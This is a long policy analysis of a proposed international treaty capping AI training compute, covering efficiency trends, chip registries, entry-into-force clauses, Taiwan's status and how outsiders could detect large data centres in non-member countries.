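The table does not account for improvements in training methods. The MIRI draft uses a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability, a figure that comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes the study's result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, but it also relies on a 2024 study, so its figure should not count as a separate measurement.

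Newer work has widened the uncertainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less training compute and found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. It had few such pairs of models and calls the method quite unreliable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that small clusters gain less than the average. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the adoption of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both changes depend on scale. If that is right, the compute needed by a country with few chips would fall by less than a factor of three each year. I would keep three as the working figure and test any provision at two and at six.

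*Efficiency vs Capability* also reports that the price of using a finished model to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. These prices fall partly because hardware gets cheaper and companies change what they charge, and partly because developers spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. With the effect of hardware removed, the paper's estimate from the prices of openly released models is 3.2-fold a year. This doesn't support the threefold figure, although the two are close, because it measures use and not training. A drafter who put 900 into the formula would wrongly conclude that, a year from now, 16 chips could match today's 10^24 models in less than a day.

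With more plausible rates the same 16 chips, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered, would need these times to match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today:

| Start of the run | Twofold fall a year | Threefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| In 1 year | 1 year | 8 months | 4 months |
| In 2 years | 6 months | 81 days | 20 days |
| In 3 years | 3 months | 27 days | 3 days |
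| In 5 years | 23 days | 3 days | 2 hours |

The parties could lower their thresholds to keep up. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can do this immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous, and the change then needs the approval of the United States and China. But at the threefold rate, the cap would have to drop to 3.7 × 10^22 within three years, and the largest cluster allowed to go unregistered would shrink from 16 chips to less than one. Inspectors would then be looking for single machines. Avoiding this is Scher and colleagues' main reason for banning research into more efficient training, but non-parties have not accepted that ban. Efficiency can also improve suddenly. The 2024 study credits the transformer alone with a 7.2-fold saving, about two years of ordinary progress, and another invention like that might give the parties little warning.

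A drafter can also use the formula to work out how many chips a holdout could have before the limit stops being credible. A holdout is a non-party with enough chips, money or expertise to matter to the limit. Suppose the parties want a year between the start of a run and a model that matches today's frontier. They could tolerate about 256,000 H100-equivalents in one holdout now, 85,000 in a year's time and 9,500 in three years. If they put the danger level at 10^26 FLOP instead, they could tolerate 3,200 now and about 120 in three years. Malaysia's estimated 1.2 million is far above all of these. The choice of danger level affects the result more than any other input and has the least evidence behind it.

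### A registry of places and a registry of chips

To apply such a figure, the parties have to know how many chips each holdout has. They cannot learn this from a registry of places, because it lists only the buildings that members declare within their own borders. Even a truthful and complete registry would look the same whether a holdout had 50 chips or 50,000.

A registry of chips records each chip when it is made and tracks it through testing, packaging, sale and installation. If a maker sells 50,000 chips to a buyer in the third country, the registry records the sale even though no inspector ever sees the building where the chips are used. The registry also reveals chips that disappear on the way to a member, because no one reports installing them.

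Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips rather than data centres. One of their reasons is that developers are learning to train a single model across distant sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each could do the work of one with 100,000, and a government set on breaking an agreement would be willing to pay, say, 30 percent more to train this way. A list of large data centres would miss all twenty. They also point out that more than 80 percent of the power used by data centres in 2024 went to work other than AI, so inspectors visiting data centres one by one would spend most of their time at sites that do little or no AI work, including some that run governments' secret networks. Chips, on the other hand, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

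The MIRI draft includes both a register of clusters and monitoring of chip production. The register includes serial numbers where they exist, and members must give 14 days' notice before they move any AI chips. Under a separate article, the technical body monitors production from the manufacture of the processor and its memory through final assembly, and production must halt at any plant it cannot monitor. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include both a registry of chip locations and production tracking, two include only a registry, and one includes only production tracking.

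A chip registry covers only factories in member countries, so a coalition without China would not see what Huawei makes. It also records only a chip's first destination, and a buyer in a third country can resell the chip to someone who has no duty to report it. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would report their location by timing messages to servers around the world. This would extend the registry across borders, but in 2024 they thought secure versions were at least two years away.

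The largest gap is the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so old chips still matter even though sales are growing 2.5-fold a year and new chips may soon outnumber them. By the formula, a cluster of 50,000 old H100s will pass 10^24 FLOP in six hours, however many newer chips the world has.

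### The balance calculation

With records of production, the parties can estimate unregistered compute by subtraction:

unregistered compute = chips produced − chips registered − chips retired

The result includes every chip the registry misses, whether it was sold openly to a non-party, smuggled, or hidden by a member. Subtracting the known sales to non-parties leaves the chips that are unaccounted for.

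Koopmanschap and Barten make a version of this calculation with public data. They start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips, measured in H100-equivalents, and trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.4 million to the mixed group that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* labels "Other". They expect that investigators could trace much of this too, leaving about a million chips unexplained. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If one owner had all of them, the cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP in 17 minutes and 10^27 in 12 days.

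The figure of one million is a judgement, and the data cannot support anything firmer. If Epoch AI's total were off by its usual margin, a factor of 1.5, production could be anywhere from 13.5 million to 30.3 million, and subtracting 15.7 million would leave a remainder anywhere from below zero to 14.6 million. Errors for different chipmakers should partly cancel, so the true range is narrower, but a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers is still imprecise. Registering a chip also requires more than tracing it to its owner. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had traced only 15 percent of the chips to the buildings that housed them.

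Delays between the sale of chips and their first use also distort the balance. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, against 20 million sold. A registry that listed only working clusters would have shown 4 million H100-equivalents as missing, when most were in warehouses or waiting for a building. This December the gap is about 13 million, nearly twice the total operating outside the United States and China. The registry therefore has to include chips in storage and in transit.

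Retirement is the easiest term in the balance to abuse, because an owner who could write off old chips without proof could sell them abroad uncounted. The MIRI draft counts broken and surplus chips as working until the technical body has certified their destruction. Nobody will certify destruction in a non-party, so the parties would keep counting its broken or destroyed chips as working. They would gradually overstate its stock, though this error is at least on the cautious side.

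AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the leading chipmakers hand over their production and sales records, which the United States and China would compare with declared compute and then check against satellite images and electricity use. Company records would be far better than estimates from earnings reports, but even a 1 percent error on production would be too large. Of the 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of this month, 1 percent is 530,000, or more than ten clusters like the third country's. To notice one such cluster by subtraction alone, the parties would need an error below a tenth of a percent, and production totals will never be that accurate. Serial numbers might allow that precision, since inspectors can check a random sample of numbered chips to see whether each is in its declared place.

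The article's proposal is also mainly about whether the United States and China are cheating each other. The balance works fairly well for this, because both countries would open their companies and sites to inspectors. For a non-party, it gives a ceiling on the number of chips the country can have, but the parties would still have to find those chips.

### Whether partial adoption can hold

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the MIRI draft, argues that the agreement can work without every country in it. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control AI chip design, chip factories, memory and lithography machines, so no outsider could make chips of the same quality. The chips already outside would wear out and go out of date. But the team also concedes that a single reckless project in a non-party could undo everyone else's restraint, and that if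 only some countries join, the cautious ones slow down while the others carry on. In the MIRI draft, it expects a US-Chinese deal without global enforcement to last only a couple of years.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the optimistic one assumes that the coalition enforces its rules on outsiders and the pessimistic one assumes that it doesn't. Critics dispute how much time can be gained by controlling chips.

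Even a small stock of chips outside the agreement threatens the 10^24 cap, because 1,000 chips are enough to break it in twelve days. At the frontier, a small stock is less dangerous at first. A country with 50,000 chips would need five years to match today's largest runs, and if the coalition had cut off supplies, it could not replace chips that failed. But if a fifth of the chips failed each year while training methods improved threefold, the remaining chips could still do the equivalent of 2.4 times as much training as the full set could a year earlier. With a twofold improvement, the figure is 1.6. The outside stock becomes less dangerous only if progress outside is slower than 1.25-fold a year, so denying chips can delay a holdout, but only a slowdown in research can stop it.

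Research outside the agreement might well slow down. Most of the leading researchers and most of the chips for experiments are in countries that would have joined, and the agreement would forbid those researchers to publish or to help outsiders. The MIRI team thinks a country with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage through better algorithms alone. The finding that gains depend on scale also suggests a slowdown. But Scher and Thiergart warn that AI systems may take over much of this research and speed it up well beyond threefold. I think a coalition should expect progress outside to be slower than the historical rate, but writing a provision that fails unless progress stops would be reckless.

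The MIRI estimate of a "couple of years" is about right for a patient holdout with 50,000 chips. Such a country would do better to wait for improved methods and then train for a shorter time than to start a five-year run today. At the threefold rate, its best plan is to wait about 19 months and train for 11, which gives it a model equal to today's frontier in two and a half years. The best plan takes a little over three years at a twofold rate and a little under two at sixfold. The estimate is too long for a country with half a million chips, which could start at once and finish in six months if it had the people. It has not already failed because Malaysia, which has that many chips, lacks the people to do this.

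The last objection is that parties will leave an agreement if they fear that someone will overtake them. People in Washington and in the companies do have that fear. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The commentary *America First* (2026) questions the premise, arguing that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could slow down alone. MIRI's estimate of a six-month American lead suggests that the country could not do so for long.

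Fear of third countries is less justified, at least for now, because the MIRI draft lets members keep using the models they already have. A non-party that trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP has exceeded the parties' cap, but it has not overtaken the members until it surpasses the models they still run, which for most holdouts is years away. But governments act on what they can confirm, and the MIRI team expects that members with their own hardware may abandon the limit and race if they are not certain they can stop an outside project. If 500,000 chips are unaccounted for, the cause could be a late delivery or a six-month training run at the frontier, and a nervous government will assume it is the training run. The agreement should therefore specify how large an unexplained gap may grow before the parties investigate, and who has to account for it. The registry's 90-day updates would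 be the natural time to check.

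## Which countries must join before a limit binds

A government that fears being overtaken is unlikely to accept a cap on training before its rivals do. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for Washington or Beijing only if each is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Treaties address this problem through their entry-into-force rule, which sets when the treaty starts to bind the countries that have ratified it (given their final consent). Under a minimum participation clause, the treaty takes effect only once enough countries, or particular countries, have ratified it, so a government can ratify early without risking being the only one restrained.

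### What the drafts require

The Miotti-Wasil draft takes effect 60 days after any two countries ratify it, even two as small as Andorra and San Marino. After that, the cap would bind the United States or China 30 days after that country ratified, whether or not the other had done so, and neither would want to go first.

The MIRI draft does not specify what brings it into force, although the 120-day deadline for the registry runs from the date it takes effect. Its structure implies that the two founding members, the United States and China, must join before it can operate, because the Executive Council appoints the head of the technical body and approves inspections. The draft should state this condition. Other countries would also scrutinize Article XIV, under which amendments take effect once the Council agrees. A country such as France or India would be accepting future limits on which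 it had no vote. Scher and colleagues expect strong states to join only if the agreement serves their interests, and they leave further Council seats to negotiation. But the Council decides by consensus, so each new seat would add a veto.

The other proposals name important countries but don't make the limit's entry into force formally depend on their joining. The Existential Risk Observatory's proposal would need both the United States and China, while Belfield's would need only the five main chip-supplying countries. Belfield thinks an international AI agency is more likely to form without China than with it, because of general antagonism, China's objections to chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries would be members. If the limit could not bind until all 33 had joined, each would have a veto.

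One AI treaty already sets how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI, though it contains principles and no limit on compute. According to Eunews, it takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay have almost no AI industry, but they have signed and could supply the other four ratifications. None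 of them had done so two years after the convention opened.

### Three precedents

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was due to start on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 countries or blocs that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it. Enough of them ratified in time. Negotiators signed the text after 1986 had ended, so nobody could change their share of consumption. A bloc with more than a third of consumption could have stopped the treaty by not ratifying, but most countries could not have done so alone.

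The Paris Agreement on climate change could take effect only after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. It did not require any particular country to join. The United States and China, which together accounted for about 38 percent of emissions, both joined in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later, less than eleven months after its adoption. It stayed in force when the United States later left, rejoined and again gave notice of withdrawal. A participation threshold normally applies only to a treaty's entry into force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to start it, unless the text provides otherwise.

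The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the strictest rule. It enters into force only when 44 listed countries, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors, have all ratified it. Nine of these ratifications are missing. India, which objected to being listed, has never signed, and neither have Pakistan and North Korea. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is therefore still not in force after 30 years, although more than 170 countries have ratified it. Its preparatory organisation has nonetheless built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which suggests that a registry of AI chips could be set up before the cap takes effect.

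Requiring a long list of countries to ratify makes a limit less likely to take effect, for arithmetical as well as political reasons. If each country independently has a 95 percent chance of ratifying within five years, the chance that all of them do is 90 percent for two countries, 60 percent for ten and about 10 percent for 44. Real decisions are not independent, since one country's refusal gives others an excuse to refuse.

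### What each rule would leave outside

If an AI agreement copied the Montreal or Paris thresholds, the United States would meet either percentage test alone, because it has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute. Countries with no AI chips could make up the other members required. The table uses the estimated shares and the working total of 40 million H100-equivalents.

| Entry rule | Who could satisfy it | Who could block it alone | Most compute left outside |
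|---|---|---|---|
| Any two countries | Andorra and San Marino | Nobody | Nearly all 40 million |
| 55 countries with 55% of compute | United States and 54 others | United States | 11.2 million |
| 11 countries with two-thirds of compute | United States and 10 others | United States | 11.2 million |
| 80% of compute | United States with China, or with its close allies | United States | 8 million |
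| United States and China, by name | Those two | Either | 7.2 million |
| United States, China and close allies, by name | All of them | Each of them | 2.8 million |

Going from the first row to the last removes over nine-tenths of the compute outside the agreement, but it gives dozens of countries a veto. The stock of AI chips would also grow while the limit waited for them to join. The Montreal Protocol took fifteen and a half months to enter into force. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it would more than triple in that time. Broad membership comes easily only when countries have little to lose by joining. More than 80 states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at an AI summit in February, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but the declaration is not a treaty.

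### Three sample clauses

The first clause uses installed compute:

> This Agreement enters into force 30 days after ratification by at least ten States that together hold at least 80 percent of the installed AI compute listed by country in Annex A.

This clause cannot guarantee that China joins. The United States and China hold 82 percent, but the United States and its close allies hold 83 percent. The threshold would have to exceed 90 percent to require China's membership, and at that level Europe and the Asian allies could also block the agreement by staying out together. Even 91 percent might not be enough, because if China has 3 million H100-equivalents rather than 4 million, everyone else holds just over 92 percent.

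The compute figures in Annex A are the other weak point. No official count of AI compute by country exists, and a government that wanted to stall could dispute every estimate. Freezing the figures, as the Montreal Protocol did, prevents countries from manipulating them, but they would soon be out of date. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips counted today would be 40 percent of the stock in a year and 16 percent in two. Updating the figures lets companies change a country's share by choosing where to install new chips. Freezing the annex but having it expire after 18 months would be a tolerable compromise.

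The second clause uses chip production:

> This Agreement enters into force 30 days after ratification by States on whose territory manufacturers made at least 90 percent of the world's AI chips in the previous calendar year, measured in H100-equivalents.

Very few countries would have to ratify, which suits a scheme like Belfield's. But which countries those are depends on which step counts as making a chip. If it is fabricating the processor, the clause almost certainly requires Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state and which could not ratify. If it is design, the United States could pass the threshold nearly alone, because NVIDIA and other large American designers dominate the market. Adding separate tests for memory and for lithography machines, which print the circuits, would bring in South Korea and the Netherlands and let each hold out for concessions. Under any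 version, China could stay outside with its own chip industry and the chips it already has.

The third clause names countries:

> This Agreement enters into force 30 days after ratification by the United States, China and any six of the twelve other States listed in Annex B. If this condition is not met within 18 months of the opening for signature, any State that has ratified may waive it for itself, and the Agreement then binds the States that have waived it.

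The Non-Proliferation Treaty used a similar formula, which required three named governments (the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom) and any 40 others to join. Under the proposed agreement, none of the twelve has a veto, and Annex B would list holders of large chip stocks so that six very small countries could not make up the rest of the required number. The waiver comes from the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons in Latin America. That treaty's full conditions were not met until 2002, but it was in force by 1969 among the countries that waived them.

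The United States and China would still each have a veto for 18 months and could use it to bargain. China, for example, might demand an end to American chip export controls before it ratified. Either country could also sign, attend all the preparatory meetings and never ratify, as the United States did with the test-ban treaty. Because of the waiver, both might be tempted to wait for others to restrain themselves first. Even so, this is the best of the three clauses, because it requires the two countries without which a cap would achieve little and does not depend on any other particular country.

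All three drafts leave a gap between the last ratification and the start of the cap, and developers would use it to train models. In the 60 days that the Miotti-Wasil draft allows, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could perform about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for one more run the size of today's largest. Under the MIRI draft, a model finished before the cap starts counts as an existing model, and its owner may keep it. Treaty law lets countries apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, so drafters could make the cap apply from signature.

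### Limits that depend on who has joined

A drafter can also tie the strictness of the limit to membership instead of setting a single all-or-nothing threshold. The agreement might start with a registry and advance notice of large runs, add a high cap once the United States and China have ratified, and lower the cap as other countries with many chips join.

One way to set the steps is to ask how much training the largest non-party could do in a year. At the rate of about 10^15 useful operations per second for each H100-equivalent, the answers are:

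| Largest chip stock in any one non-party | Training possible in a year |
|---|---|
| 4 million (China) | 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 1.2 million (Malaysia) | 3.8 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 50,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 32 | 10^24 FLOP |

If the parties set their cap at the figure on the right, no outsider could exceed it within a year. The first two figures are above today's largest runs, so under this rule a cap would not restrain anyone until both China and Malaysia had joined. The parties could not set a cap of 10^24 FLOP until no outsider had more than 32 chips, which will never happen. The rule is too cautious for a country without a leading developer, such as Malaysia, so a drafter could discount that country's chip stock. Better training methods would shorten the time an outsider needs, so the table would also need regular revision.

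A 1936 naval treaty is a precedent for making a limit depend on which countries accept it. The United States, Britain and France agreed to limit the guns of new battleships to a calibre of 14 inches. If any party to the earlier Washington Naval Treaty did not accept this by April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches. Japan did not accept, so the limit rose. The United States then put 16-inch guns on its new ships, but Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns and kept them. The clause protected the parties from a permanent disadvantage, but it also let one outsider loosen the limit for all of them.

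If the limit tightens as more countries join, a new member can lower it for developers in the existing member countries, so their governments may quietly prefer that others stay out. Tightening the limit on fixed dates, with a delay if countries named in the agreement have not joined, would reduce this problem because no one country's decision to join would trigger the change.

Other staged schemes depend on trust or technology. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with a joint US-Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyber operations. The two countries would then exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and test ways of verifying chip use before any full agreement. Belfield would begin with a chip registry, which could start with reports from just six companies,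 and would withhold chips from non-participants only in the fourth and last phase.

Finke instead proposes a cap that rises in steps as safety conditions are met. Finke warns that if a condition requires a particular country to take part, that country gains considerable influence over how long the restrictions last. Named countries can therefore delay the end of an agreement as well as its start. Wagman proposes slowing development when agreed warning signs appear, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Those signs may track the danger better than the number of members does, but they are harder to check than a list of ratifications because they mostly appear inside companies.

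### Taiwan

According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors used in AI chips. An agreement that ignored Taiwan would not control the supply of chips. But China claims the island, and a treaty between states has no obvious place for it. The Miotti-Wasil draft is open to "all States" and requires ratifications to be sent to the UN Secretary-General. In 2007 the Secretary-General rejected Taiwan's attempt to join the UN convention on discrimination against women.

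Taiwan has been awkward to include even in a looser grouping. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) lists the seven countries that signed a US-led declaration on technology supply chains in December 2025. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed, though both are on Belfield's list of five.

The government in Taipei ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but lost China's seat at the United Nations the next year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency stopped treating it as a member. Inspections continued under a three-way agreement between the agency, Taipei and Washington, which is the arrangement Scher and colleagues want to copy. It survived the American switch of recognition to Beijing in 1979. The agreement had force because Taiwan relied on the United States for nuclear supplies and protection,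 and Washington used this leverage twice to press Taiwan to stop work that could have led to a weapon.

An AI version would be harder to write because China would help to run the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present to approve a training run above 10^22 FLOP, so Taiwan would have to admit officials of a government that claims its territory. The arrangement could admit only the technical body's own staff and American inspectors, if China accepted their findings.

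The MIRI draft's trade provisions raise a more urgent problem. If the parties treated Taiwan as an outsider, they would normally refuse it the equipment its chip factories need. If they treated it as a member, each transfer would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so China could block lithography machines for TSMC. The three-way arrangement would therefore need a standing equipment licence, valid while Taiwan admits inspectors. It would also need a statement that nothing in it affects any claim to sovereignty, so that China could not register Taiwan's clusters as its own. Taiwan would surely want an assurance against "protective action" too, since the draft's ban on using force for territorial gain would do little to reassure it.

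Another option is to open the agreement to economies as well as states. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China became a member. Similar wording would let Taiwan accept the obligations directly and count towards a production threshold, but China may be less flexible about an agreement that deals with security. If Taiwan can only make a separate arrangement, the agreement's entry into force should not depend on it, because any party to those talks could then delay the whole agreement. The arrangement could instead be due, say, 120 days after entry into force, the same deadline as for the registry, and equipment deliveries would continue in the meantime.

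## Finding large clusters in countries that declare nothing

A country that neither joins the agreement nor accepts inspectors under an arrangement like Taiwan's does not have to tell the coalition anything about its chips. The coalition has to rely on what it can see from outside, what its own companies know and what people tell it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, each of which could verify compliance on its own if states fully built it. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and a fourth uses interviews with staff. A country that admits nobody can block all four. The other two are whistleblowers and national intelligence, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of both unclear. They treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements, but the coalition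 has to rely heavily on these in a country outside the agreement.

### What each source shows and misses

Sales records are the best place to start, because companies based in likely parties supply most of the chips in likely non-parties. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip companies such as NVIDIA and AMD and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They rate such tracking as very useful for international checks on clusters as small as 16 chips, but give satellites that rating only for clusters of at least 10,000 chips. If a maker sold 50,000 chips to a buyer in a non-party, the parties would know how many to look for before finding the building. But the records don't cover resales or chips the non-party makes itself. Epoch AI's customs-based estimates can narrow the search to a country but not to an address.

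Satellite images can show where a large cluster is. Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. It then estimates the site's power from the size and number of the fans. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. It expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some errors are larger. Its first estimate for one Microsoft building in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

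Satellites can photograph a site without the host country's permission. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track a Chinese campus building by building. Images showed land clearing in October 2023. In June 2025, 20 months later, coloured streaks over the cooling fans indicated that the fans were turning and the first building was in use. The campus passed 50,000 H100-equivalents in its third year and had an estimated 81,000 by August 2026. A coalition watching from the start would have had more than two years' warning before the campus passed 50,000.

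Satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Malaysia covers about 330,000 square kilometres, so imaging it once would cost about $5 million at the lowest price and about $100 million at $300 per square kilometre. Analysts would then have to search the images.

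Thermal images help show whether a finished building is in use. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, the monitoring company SynMax's account of its own work, describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt unit with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units were in place, but the roof was uniformly cold, so the unit was not yet running. A country outside the agreement can bar drones from its airspace. Satellites also record heat, but in less detail.

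Electricity records would show a large, steady load, but a non-party's utilities are unlikely to share them, and outsiders can see only the power lines and substations. Even complete records would not show whether the load came from AI, because cryptocurrency mines can draw a similar amount of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That is an average of 75 megawatts each, about as much as the computing equipment in the third country's data centre would need. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting sites with unusual power use, even aluminium smelters, to confirm that they are what their operators claim, but this works only where inspectors can enter.

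Public announcements often provide the first lead. Epoch AI finds sites through company statements, news reports, other databases and social media, and at Horinger it also used a notice from the local government. Secret government projects lack the reason to publicise their data centres that companies looking for customers have. Announcements can also be wrong. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna said that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. Images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judges that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

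Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted communications and agents' reports, but there is little public evidence of how well this works for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't help with a search.

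Informants can reveal what the chips are doing, which satellites cannot. The MIRI draft offers asylum and safe travel to people who report dangerous AI activities, and its wording appears to cover people in non-parties. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international checks at every cluster size. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the results depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Their caution seems right for non-parties, where an engineer may see nothing to report because the project breaks no promise by the government.

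### How small a cluster outsiders can find

The MIRI draft gives rough judgements by cluster size. Koopmanschap and Barten examine each detection method and reach similar conclusions. They assume that 1,000 chips need about one megawatt.

| H100-equivalents | MIRI draft's judgement | Evidence in Koopmanschap and Barten | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | Well above the size at which satellites are reliable | 3 hours |
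| 10,000 | Probably findable | Mostly detectable, but near the limit | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | Cooling looks like that of ordinary commercial buildings | 12 days |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | No distinctive outward sign | 4 months |

The limit of about 10,000 chips, or 10 megawatts, comes from a single test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, though four is a small number. Such a test can also include only data centres that somebody has already found. It measures whether the program recognises a site in an image, but the parties would also need a reason to examine images of that location.

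Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than researchers using open sources can. But none of these judgements allows for an owner who deliberately hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Epoch AI's progress shows how much open research can find. The data that Koopmanschap and Barten used covered 15 percent of the world's AI chips. In September, Epoch AI's data covered 44 percent of AI compute, although Epoch AI doesn't try to find everything.

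These detection limits are far too coarse to enforce the MIRI draft's cap, which a cluster of 1,000 chips could break unnoticed. Detection works better for training runs at today's frontier, but this advantage will shrink as training methods improve. If the parties want a year to respond, they can now tolerate up to 256,000 chips in one holdout. That number will fall to the detection limit of 10,000 in about three years at the threefold rate, or in less than two at the sixfold rate. After that, a cluster too small to find reliably could match a model at today's frontier within a year.

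### The third country's data centre from outside

The power needed for 50,000 H100s can be worked out in four steps:

1. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone need 35 megawatts.
2. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. The 6,250 servers need 64 megawatts.
3. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 73 megawatts.
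4. Cooling and electrical losses multiply this by 1.2 to 1.4, so the whole site needs between 87 and 102 megawatts at its peak.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares a one-gigawatt site to around a million American homes, so the third country's data centre would use as much electricity as about 90,000 to 100,000 homes. It would need a substation and three or four cooling towers, if they were like those in Omaha. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, the whole site would cost about $2.8 billion, so banks, builders and equipment suppliers would probably know about it too.

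The size of the building is harder to predict. Khazna announced 100 megawatts on 100,000 square metres at Ajman. At that ratio, 73 megawatts would take up 73,000 square metres, or about ten football pitches. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 2,000 square metres for 10,000 chips, this site would need only 10,000 square metres. Either building would be obvious in a high-resolution image of the right place. But Epoch AI misses many sites of about this size, so this one might go unnoticed if nobody had a reason to look there.

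An analyst who estimates the number of chips from a site's power gets a wide range. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, while the site in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* has 840 because its chips do more work for the same power. A 73-megawatt site could therefore have 35,000 H100-equivalents with Horinger's mix of chips or 61,000 with Omaha's. Sales records could narrow the range by showing which chips the country bought.

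### What a discovery does not reveal

Even if sales records and images both show that the third country has 50,000 chips in a working data centre, the parties still don't know whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would struggle to classify a cluster's work from outside measurements such as power use unless they also had temporary access to the code, at least if the government wanted to mislead them. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without information about customers.

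The agreement should therefore base its first response on the size of the cluster, which the parties can estimate. The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council ask a non-party for information. A sensible clause would require the Council to ask whenever two independent sources point to a cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and to offer a voluntary visit by inspectors whom the country accepts.

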